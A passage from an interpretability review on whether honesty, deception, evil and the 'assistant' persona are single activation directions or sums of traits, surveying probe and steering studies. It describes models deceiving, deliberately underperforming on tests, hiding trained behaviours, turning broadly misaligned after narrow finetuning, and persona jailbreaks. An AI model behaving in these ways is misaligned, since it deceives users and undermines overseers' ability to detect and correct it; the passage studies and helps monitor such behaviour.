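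Their steering experiment gives this reading some support. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, most of the specific directions made the correct answer more likely relative to a wrong one, while the general direction made it less likely. If the general direction were the common core of truthfulness, it should have helped. But the effects were small. The log-probability difference changed by +0.05 and −0.07 on average, which changes the odds by about 5% and 7%. The direction for sycophantic lying lowered the relative likelihood of the correct answer more than the general one did, so the general direction may have failed because it included part of the sycophantic one.

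The same study gives a reason to distrust the low cosines between truth probes. The activations varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and an ordinary cosine also counts the thousands of dimensions in which they barely vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the inner product by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

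This measure predicted probe transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The near-perfect fit is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test texts, and a probe whose readings closely match those of an accurate probe is bound to be accurate too. Still, two truth probes with a low ordinary cosine can give very similar readings.

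### Intending to mislead

A probe for intent to deceive must not depend on whether the statement is true. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed the same factual statements after instructions to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and trained a probe to distinguish the two instructions. The probe transferred well to models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on tests, with AUROCs above 0.96.

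Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that this success doesn't extend to deception in general. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs and forgery, and trained a probe on each in Gemma-2-9B. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that a probe couldn't rely on how the statement ended. Across ten test datasets, the probe trained with the original instruction had a mean AUROC of 0.69. The best single probe reached 0.72, and choosing the best type of deception for each dataset raised the mean to 0.80.

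The last figure is too optimistic, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. On new data written for each type, the matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with at most three expected by chance. The types also overlapped a lot. Readings from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of about 0.85. The 16 types therefore probably reflect more than one direction, but far fewer than 16.

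A model told to deceive may also be in a different internal state from one that decides to deceive on its own. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B, using some prompts that told the model to deceive and others that only gave it an incentive. The directions from the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. In a regression, one direction would explain 27% of the variance in the other for fabrication and 19% for omission.

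Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception were at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. Steering also worked across the two settings. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. The directions for the two kinds of deception seem to share a component but otherwise differ substantially, although Luikham tested only one model.

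A probe's signal can reverse on other kinds of lying. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe on direct fabrications and tested it on four kinds of lie in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column shows how well a new probe did when they trained and tested it on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

| Kind of lie | AUROC of the fabrication probe | AUROC of a fresh probe |
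|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity on request | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, which the model was trained to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving wrong answers to questions about weapons and hacking | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 means the probe usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. A model that denies having dangerous knowledge may sound like one that cautiously declines a request, and the probe could have learned to treat caution as a sign of honesty. A probe that used Bürger's two directions also did badly on these denials, with an AUROC of 0.15, so negation isn't the explanation. Training on a mixture of fabrication, omission and exaggeration was not the best option on any of the four tests.

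How to interpret a deception probe also depends on whether the probed model is the one deceiving. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on the work of Gemini agents, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the agents' transcripts. Those activations can't contain Gemini's intent, so the probe must have detected something that a reader of the transcripts could notice.

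### One honesty direction in four settings

The best case for a single direction comes from steering. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built an honesty direction for Llama-3.3-70B from only 50 scenarios. In each, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differ only in their final instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. Omitting the mistake counts as dishonest, so the direction covers concealment as well as false statements.

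Their main method changes a token's activation only if its reading $\rho$ along the unit direction $\hat v$ falls below a threshold $m$. It then moves the reading to a fixed target $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

They applied the same direction in four settings that were not used to build it. One was MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to lie and compares its statements with beliefs it expresses elsewhere.

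| Setting | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% |
| Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the crew | Games won by the crew when only the impostors are steered | 49% | 95% |
| AuditBench, where models hide a trained behaviour | Hidden behaviours that an investigator finds | about 40%, with the benchmark's own honesty steering | 80 to 90% |
| A model that bad financial advice has made broadly misaligned | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% |

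This method also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks, because many harmless tokens fell below the threshold. A judge preferred its answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time. This loss of ability could also have raised the crew's win rate, since impostors that play badly lose more games. But a gentler method, which moves each token in proportion to its distance from the threshold, did far less damage and still raised the MASK score to 75.5% and the crew's win rate to 80%. Lost ability is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

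The training scenarios contained no games and no hidden behaviours, so the transfer is good evidence that different kinds of dishonesty have something in common. It doesn't show that the common part is simple. The honest replies in the training data stated the truth, but they also admitted fault and volunteered details. A vector of the form

$$r_{\text{honest}} = r_{\text{truthful}} + r_{\text{forthcoming}} + r_{\text{admits fault}}$$

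could improve all four scores, with different parts doing the work in different settings. Being forthcoming would help an investigator find a hidden behaviour and would ruin an impostor's game, even if the model's regard for the truth stayed the same.

Herbster and colleagues don't try to break the honesty vector into simpler parts. One could test whether it has such parts by deriving directions for truth, disclosure and admitting fault from unrelated texts, removing each from the honesty vector, and repeating the four tests. If all four improvements remained after each removal, honesty would look much more like a basic component. Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector may not be enough for some threats, and they leave sycophancy, where Ying's truth probes failed, to future work.

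### Misleading without lying

The dealer who mentions only the inspection has said nothing false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls this pragmatic distortion, meaning technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. A direction for the truth of statements can't detect it, even in principle, though one for the intent to mislead might.

There is little evidence either way. Luikham planned to include distortion but struggled to get the model to produce it spontaneously. *AgentDecept* has a probe for equivocation, but falsification made up most of its positive examples. Natarajan and colleagues report the most relevant result. Their "partial truth" probe fell into the same cluster as those for overt lies and concealment. The average correlation within that cluster was 0.53, so misleading by partial truth may share something with lying. But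 they had told the model to deceive in every case, so the probes could be correlated because they all detect that instruction.

Manipulation also includes more than misleading people. Someone can manipulate a friend through guilt, flattery or false urgency without trying to change the friend's factual beliefs. The truth and deception datasets weren't designed to capture this, so "non-manipulative" could be a separate component from "honest", or the two could overlap heavily.

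No published study appears to have measured the cosines between directions for honesty, manipulation and harmlessness in the same model. *SteeringSafety* (2025) shows that steering one safety-related behaviour often changes others, usually for the worse, but these side effects don't reveal the angles between directions. The closest geometric evidence comes from probes trained on Ying's dataset, which contrasts ethical with unethical behaviour. These probes could tell true facts from false ones, so "true" and "good" may share a component. Some of that overlap could come from the dataset, since one of its examples of ethical behaviour is telling a jury the correct information.

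A single cosine between honesty and harmlessness wouldn't show how closely the two are related, because the result depends on how the directions are extracted. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) extracted directions for the same four values from the same model and questions in several ways. Cosines between the directions were 0.70 to 0.85 with methods that compared prompted activations with a baseline, but below 0.20 with probes. One of the baseline methods used the same neutral prompts for every value, so some of the higher overlap may be artificial. With that method, honesty could seem to make up most of harmlessness, while with probes on the same model the two could seem nearly unrelated.

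## Evil and misaligned characters

People usually describe a character by listing traits, so a character should be a good candidate for a sum of trait directions. An evil character, for example, harms people and usually deceives and manipulates them too. If a model represented "evil" as a sum, it could learn one of these traits without the others, whereas if it used a single axis, training it on one kind of bad behaviour could bring out the rest.

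### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Their method described the character in an assistant's instructions, but a model that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably follow instructions. To follow these directions through training, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). They gave the model a description of a man called Alex and the start of a hypothetical situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and let it continue the text. In one description Alex wants others to suffer, and in the opposite one he has strong ethics and likes to help.

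Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 combinations. A judge model scores each continuation on coherence and on how well it shows the intended character, and the researchers discard any that fail either test. They average the activations over the tokens of each remaining text, then compute the evil vector as the difference between the two characters' means.

They repeated this at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They could extract a working evil vector after only 0.22% of pretraining. The direction may form even earlier, but the method can't extract it until the model can write coherent text. The vector's cosine similarity with the final one started at only about 0.3 and rose steadily. Yet evil vectors steered the model throughout pretraining, and early ones still worked on the finished assistant.

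A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, but the early vector would explain only 9% of the final one in a regression. Pushing the finished model along the early vector is the same as pushing it along the final one at 30% strength, plus a larger perpendicular push. If the perpendicular part doesn't affect how evil the text is, steering will still work. The model's representation of evil could therefore have changed a good deal during training even if the early vector still steers the finished model.

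### Four kinds of evil

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also classified the kinds of evil in the texts, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: instrumental evil (harm as a means to an end), threatened egotism (attacking people after a challenge), idealism (harm that a moral cause supposedly justifies) and sadism (harm for pleasure). GPT-4o labelled the continuations used to build the evil vector. Threatened egotism and idealism were rare at every stage, while sadism became more common early in training. Sadism also increased in a second model, Apertus-8B.

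The prompts may account for some of this. In one of the evil descriptions, Alex takes satisfaction in the pain he causes, so more sadism could mean only that the model had become better at matching the description.

The researchers counted the four kinds in text but never extracted a direction for any of them, so they did not test whether evil is a sum. Directions extracted from the same continuations would have fit well automatically, because the evil vector pools all four kinds. Moskvoretskii and colleagues link the growth of sadism to the vector's movement during training. The changing mix of texts could produce the same link, because a growing share of sadistic texts would turn the vector toward sadism even if the model represented all four kinds exactly as before.

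The evil vector also depended on the format of the text it was extracted from. The researchers extracted vectors from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories, and the three had cosines below 0.5 with one another. Using a different judge model hardly changed the vectors, so the judge isn't the cause. Each vector made the model more evil in the other formats, though the dialogue vector had only a weak effect on stories. The kind of evil also differed between vectors. For example, the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. A regression that took "evil" from dialogues and "sadistic" from stories could therefore fail just because the formats differ.

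### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning, or training a finished model further on a small dataset, offers another way to compare the sum and shared-axis pictures. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

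If "misaligned" were a sum of separate components for bad medical advice, bad financial advice, insecure code and so on, training on bad medical advice should strengthen only the medical component. Models trained on different topics should then change in nearly perpendicular directions. If there is instead a shared axis, training on any kind of bad behaviour can strengthen it and so affect answers on every topic.

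In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared misaligned models by taking the difference in mean activations between each model's misaligned and aligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting directions had pairwise cosines mostly above 0.8. If every cosine were 0.8 and the remainders were perpendicular, the shared component would account for 80% of each direction's squared length. Ablating one model's direction in other misaligned models also made them better behaved, which is hard to explain if each model had learned something separate.

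Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They finetuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about topics such as health, law and car maintenance, then steered with each of the 1,000 SAE features whose activation had increased most. A "toxic persona" feature, which normally fires on the speech of morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The team ranked features by their average increase over nine misaligned models, which favours features those models share, but a single model was enough to find the most relevant ones.

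*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found that finetuning four open-weight models strengthened their features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, which are characters that users ask a model to play to get around its safety training. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. A sum of simpler traits would need traits like deception and manipulation. But if either feature can make a model broadly misaligned by itself, its direction probably contains part of a shared axis.

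### Where the shared direction breaks down

The cosines are not high for every dataset. Li and colleagues extracted directions from 32-billion-parameter OLMo and Qwen models, including some trained on data written as code. They also rewrote advice and opinions as code without changing the content.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
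| OLMo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

In the OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own direction cut this to 1.3%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. The shared direction may therefore be specific to models trained on advice and ordinary conversation. Some of the low cosines could reflect noise, because changing the format also made the training much less effective, leaving a weaker effect to measure. But noise alone is unlikely to explain why the misalignment rate tripled.

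*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) seems to contradict this, because it reports a structure common to code and three kinds of advice. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same response twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each topic. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

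Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because Nadaf contrasted reckless and cautious speakers in every topic. Subspaces for writing style, which he built in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.80. The two studies can also both be right, because Nadaf studied the model before finetuning. The model could have a single representation of a reckless speaker without insecure-code training moving the model in that direction.

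### Other explanations for the shared direction

The directions may also look alike because they come from similar data. In Haseeb and Tahir (2026), *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, the directions for models trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice all came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. The authors acknowledge that such a direction may encode content or style. Their best evidence is a behavioural test. They ranked 368 attention heads in each model by how much each one moved activations toward that model's direction, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output gave these results:

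| Finetuning data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the models clearly depend on some of the same parts. Those parts need not represent evil. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow finetuning weakens directions that support safe behaviour in many areas. In that case, the models would share a loss of alignment rather than a malicious character. An OpenAI experiment counts against the simplest version of this idea. Wang and colleagues finetuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version.

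Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to surface features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but this quick recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for response length. A shared direction could likewise reflect a common length or tone in the training answers.

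### What the shared direction leaves out

The best test of the remainders would be to project the shared direction out of each model's own direction and steer with what is left, as Park and colleagues did for categories of harm. The closest evidence is an ablation by Nadaf, in which removing the persona subspace from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers reduced misalignment by 36% (interval 17 to 52%). Removing a random subspace had almost no effect. The remaining misalignment could come from directions outside the persona subspace, or the ablation may have been too weak to remove it.

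Removing the same subspace throughout finetuning had a much larger effect, reducing misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Removing the subspace may therefore have kept the model from learning to act as a bad adviser at all. That would prevent broad misalignment without showing what it consists of.

The models' behaviour differs in ways that a single axis can't explain. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Across eight models and 13 datasets, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues,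 2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ a lot on eight separate behaviours.

A shared axis with substantial remainders fits the results better than a single axis alone. If only the position along one axis mattered, two models at the same point should misbehave in the same ways. The sarcasm feature also shows that the remainders need not be moral traits.

### Acting badly and describing oneself as bad

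If finetuning gave a model a complete evil character, the model should also describe itself as evil. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by finetuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets. They showed each finetuned model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also measured how often each model gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts at a question.

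| Finetuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or extreme-sports advice | 96 to 100% | 87 to 93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models trained on legal and security advice were among the most harmful, yet they always identified with the aligned system and disowned what they had written. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless but only 14% if it was very harmful. The difference between advice and code can't explain the split between models, because the models trained on legal and security advice behaved like the one trained on code.

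In a preliminary analysis of the activations, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned in every model. Weckauff and colleagues take this as a sign that models encode the two separately. The angle is weak evidence, because the directions came from different tasks with different prompts, which can make even directions for the same concept nearly perpendicular. The models' behaviour is more convincing evidence, but it doesn't show a complete separation, since the models that chose the aligned description still rated themselves as more misaligned on other questions than the original model did.

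### Seven traits during finetuning

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing harmlessness with narrower traits. The paper extracts directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility, sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each direction is the difference between a model's mean activations when it is instructed to show the trait and when it is instructed to show the opposite, using the same 30 questions.

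The four desirable traits had average cosines of 0.24 to 0.38 with one another, depending on the model. Their average cosines with the other three traits were between −0.20 and −0.45. Some overlap comes from the wording of the instructions. One instruction for the opposite of power-seeking tells the model to be "fully corrigible", so the directions for power-seeking and corrigibility were bound to point partly in opposite directions.

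These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of "harmless" the other six traits could explain. If we reverse the three undesirable traits and assume that all seven directions have the same pairwise cosine $c$, the share is

$$R^2 = \frac{6c^2}{1+5c}$$

The cosines had an average absolute value of 0.24 in Qwen and 0.42 in Gemma. At those averages, the other six traits would account for about 15% and 34% of the harmlessness direction. Harmlessness may overlap with them more than the average trait does, so the true shares could be higher. But unless it is very unusual, the other six leave most of its direction unexplained. The list of traits includes honesty but has no direct measure of manipulation or care.

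Nghiem and colleagues then finetuned the models on four datasets, three with harmful content and one with school mathematics, and measured how the average reading for each trait changed. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in these changes. A change in harmlessness alone would produce a similar pattern of weights, because it would also shift the readings for every overlapping trait. The weights therefore don't establish that misalignment is a combination of these traits. The last column shows the pattern for harmlessness alone, calculated from the average cosines in the Llama model.

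| Trait | Weight in the main axis | Weight if only harmlessness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Helpfulness | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Honesty | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Corrigibility | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Sycophancy | −0.21 | −0.28 |
| Power-seeking | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| Confidence | −0.30 | −0.28 |

The two columns have a cosine of 0.95. A change in helpfulness alone would also match the main axis well, with a cosine of 0.92, so we can't tell from the weights whether finetuning changed seven traits or one. Nghiem and colleagues show that the main axis remains dominant after they correct for the overlaps, but a change along one trait direction would also remain one-dimensional, so this result doesn't show how many traits changed.

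The main axis isn't specific to misalignment either. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the readings in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The researchers also trained models on harmless and dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless answers moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous ones. Yet after training on harmless answers, at most 0.5% of any model's responses were misaligned, compared with 7 to 26% after training on dangerous ones. Some of the movement probably comes from finetuning of any kind. This doesn't directly undermine the direction Soligo and colleagues found, because that direction separates good answers from bad ones within a finetuned model.

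Information that the main axis leaves out helps detect misalignment. Two Llama models had moved equally far along the axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. On three new datasets, a monitor that used only the distance along the axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, while one that used all seven readings missed 1.8%. An evil persona vector missed 3.7% but raised false alarms on a quarter of the safe checkpoints. The honesty reading alone missed 2.8%, even though honesty has half the weight of harmlessness in the main axis.

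## The default assistant among hundreds of trait directions

Developers train chat models to play a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. "A good assistant" is a broad evaluative concept, and anyone explaining it would soon list traits. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped where this character lies among hundreds of role and trait directions in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

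### Hundreds of roles and traits

Lu and colleagues used a language model to help write 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and swarm, and five instructions for playing each one. Under every instruction, the model being studied answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model selected the answers in which the model played the role, either fully or while still calling itself an AI. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations over these answers to get each role's vector.

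They then subtracted the average role vector and computed principal components. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble an AI assistant's usual work, such as evaluator and consultant. When the model answered without a role, its activations on this component lay within about 3% of the assistant-like end of the range. On the next nine components, they were much closer to the middle.

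Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits. They built each trait vector by contrasting instructions to show the trait with instructions to avoid it. Four components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, while Llama needed seven. The first component again seemed to measure likeness to the assistant, with traits such as conscientious and calm at one end and flippant and bitter at the other. This fits the online guess that fewer than ten components would cover most of the variation in conceptions of goodness, though many of the 240 traits, such as "poetic" and "technical", have little to do with goodness.

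The traits closest to the default answers differed between models. They included calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama. Therefore, a single set of trait weights might not describe "a good assistant" even across these three models.

### How to compute the Assistant Axis

The first principal component need not measure likeness to the assistant in every model, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly. If $d$ is the average activation for default answers and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the vectors for fully played roles, the axis is

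$$a = d - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d - r_i\right)$$

At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in every model.

The right-hand side shows that the axis is exactly the average of $n$ contrasts, each between the assistant and one role. Like the pooled harm direction, the axis is a sum by construction, so it depends on which roles are listed. A list with many ghosts and bards gives an axis that points away from fantasy. A list of swindlers and tyrants would probably have given one with more moral content.

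The trait vectors come from separate prompts, so the axis would not automatically be a sum of them. In Qwen, the traits most aligned with the assistant end included transparent, grounded and flexible, while enigmatic, subversive and dramatic were at the other end. Lu and colleagues measured the cosine between the axis and each trait but never fitted the axis as a weighted sum of traits, and the separate cosines can't show how much the traits explain together. Suppose "transparent" and "grounded" each had a cosine of 0.5 with the axis. Together they would explain half of its squared length if they were perpendicular, but only 28% if they had a cosine of 0.8 with each other.

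We would learn little from fitting the axis to all 240 traits, because so many overlapping directions could fit almost any axis and their individual weights would be unstable. We would learn more by choosing a few traits in advance, such as honest and caring, and comparing their fit with that of mismatched traits such as technical and poetic.

### Goodness, role and style

Lu and colleagues found that the roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. They had the model answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful one. The first answer's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second question, so it accounts for only 15 to 27% of the variation. The model gave very few harmful answers after first answers near the assistant end. Lu and colleagues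 conclude that leaving the assistant persona makes it possible for the model to take on harmful traits, but doesn't guarantee it.

Steering toward the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character, but a direction that only ended the role-play would also do this. Steering the other way increased harmful answers only slightly. It made the models more likely to claim a human or mystical identity, and strong steering often produced theatrical, poetic prose. If the axis were mainly about goodness, steering away from the assistant should have produced harmful characters more often.

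The axis is also different from the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.12 between the two in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B. In a regression, refusal would explain at most 1.4% of the axis.

The formula could also remove virtues from the axis. If a model is just as honest when it plays a teacher as when it answers as itself, honesty cancels out of that contrast. Some evidence suggests that personas keep much of the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compared the SAE features active when Gemma-3-4B answered as itself, played one of four personas, or wrote a story. At the middle of the three layers studied, the assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the personas but only seven with the stories.

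Danilov and colleagues also steered with each selected feature to see what it did. Most of the features with a clear effect made the text more vivid, changed its tone, or introduced a subject such as animals or teaching. A few made a persona act like the assistant again, for example by repeatedly asking whether it could help. None of the main groups corresponds to a virtue. But they had discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, which would exclude a feature for honesty if the model was honest throughout.

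### The axis in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using translated prompts with 30 roles and 50 questions. The 30 non-English axes had a mean cosine of 0.743 with the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. At the mean cosine, the English axis would account for about 55% of the squared length of another language's axis.

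Noise accounts for little of the gap between the English and Swahili axes. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If the English and Swahili axes were identical, noise of this size would lower the cosine between them only to about 0.93. Poor translation could have contributed more, since no native speakers checked the prompts. Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one, except Chinese, whose axis had a cosine of 0.621 with it. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the assistant in Chinese may be defined partly by following rules, but this is speculative.

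These results make a universal decomposition less likely, but they don't rule it out. Suppose that in English the axis is a weighted sum of trait directions $t_i$, and that a linear map $M$ turns every English direction into its Swahili counterpart. Then

$$a = \sum_i w_i\, t_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad M a = \sum_i w_i\, M t_i$$

If the trait directions moved with the axis, the same weights would work in both languages, even if the two axes pointed in quite different directions. If only the axis moved, the weights would have to change. Yoo and colleagues didn't extract directions for individual traits, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth. Either way, a researcher can't fit a Swahili axis with English trait vectors and expect the result to describe the Swahili assistant.

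The harm direction seems to vary less between languages. In the multilingual study of refusal, it was strongly aligned across languages, though that study used a different model. If the Assistant Axis were mostly harmlessness, we would expect it to be similarly stable.

Yoo and colleagues also approximated each axis as a weighted sum of simpler directions for words rather than traits, using only positive weights. Each direction makes the model more disposed to say one word or symbol from its vocabulary. The method selected "recommendations" or "policies" first in 26 of the 31 languages. The words whose directions pointed most strongly away from the assistant were often Chinese words for "eternal" or "forever". These words fit a contrast between a consultant's report and a fantasy story better than one between good and evil.

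The different directions had similar effects on behaviour. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant on a persona jailbreak in nine languages, using each language's own axis produced harmful assistance only 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis.

### Teaching one trait and measuring the others

If good character were a single thing, teaching a model one virtue should strengthen the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues tested this with 24 traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). They induced each trait by one of four methods: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, finetuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. They then measured all 24 traits in the resulting model and called the effect on the other traits spillover. The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B,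 its base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

Finetuning on one trait also changed other traits, typically by about a quarter as much, and some of these changes were undesirable. Finetuning on cooperation, for example, made models less agreeable and less caring toward users, by 0.52 standard deviations each, and raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations.

Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits to look for groups of traits that rise and fall together. Three factors accounted for about half the variance and were very similar in all three models. A trait's loading on a factor is roughly its correlation with that factor.

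| Factor | Traits with the largest loadings |
|---|---|
| First | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81) |
| Second | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
| Third | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

Honesty and care load on different factors, which is evidence against a single behavioural axis for goodness. But Hunter and colleagues used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and favours solutions in which each trait loads mainly on one factor. This tends to split up any general factor, so the analysis may understate what the virtues have in common.

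Spillover is also hard to reconcile with the simplest geometric account, because it can be asymmetric. Finetuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but finetuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. If teaching a trait pushed activations along its direction, and every other trait changed in proportion to its cosine with that direction, spillover would be symmetric because cosines are. Part of the asymmetry may come from the training texts, since examples of humility probably also show a lack of narcissism.

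### Why opposite behaviours need not be opposite directions

Hunter and colleagues also looked for the behavioural factors in activations, but only in an earlier version of the project. That version used a different model (Qwen3-8B-Base) and a somewhat different list of 24 traits, and its behavioural analysis had found six factors. The team finetuned one model per trait, then gave each model 50 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved from the original model's.

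All 276 cosines between these 24 directions were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, and a common drift made up about 52% of each direction's length. This resembles the shared-axis picture, but the shared part may not concern character. In the later behavioural experiments, finetuning on data that targeted no trait also shifted the traits, and spillover tended to make Qwen3.5-9B more like its base model. A return toward the base model can't explain the drift in activations, because the models that showed it started as base models. They may instead have learned to answer in the style of the training data.

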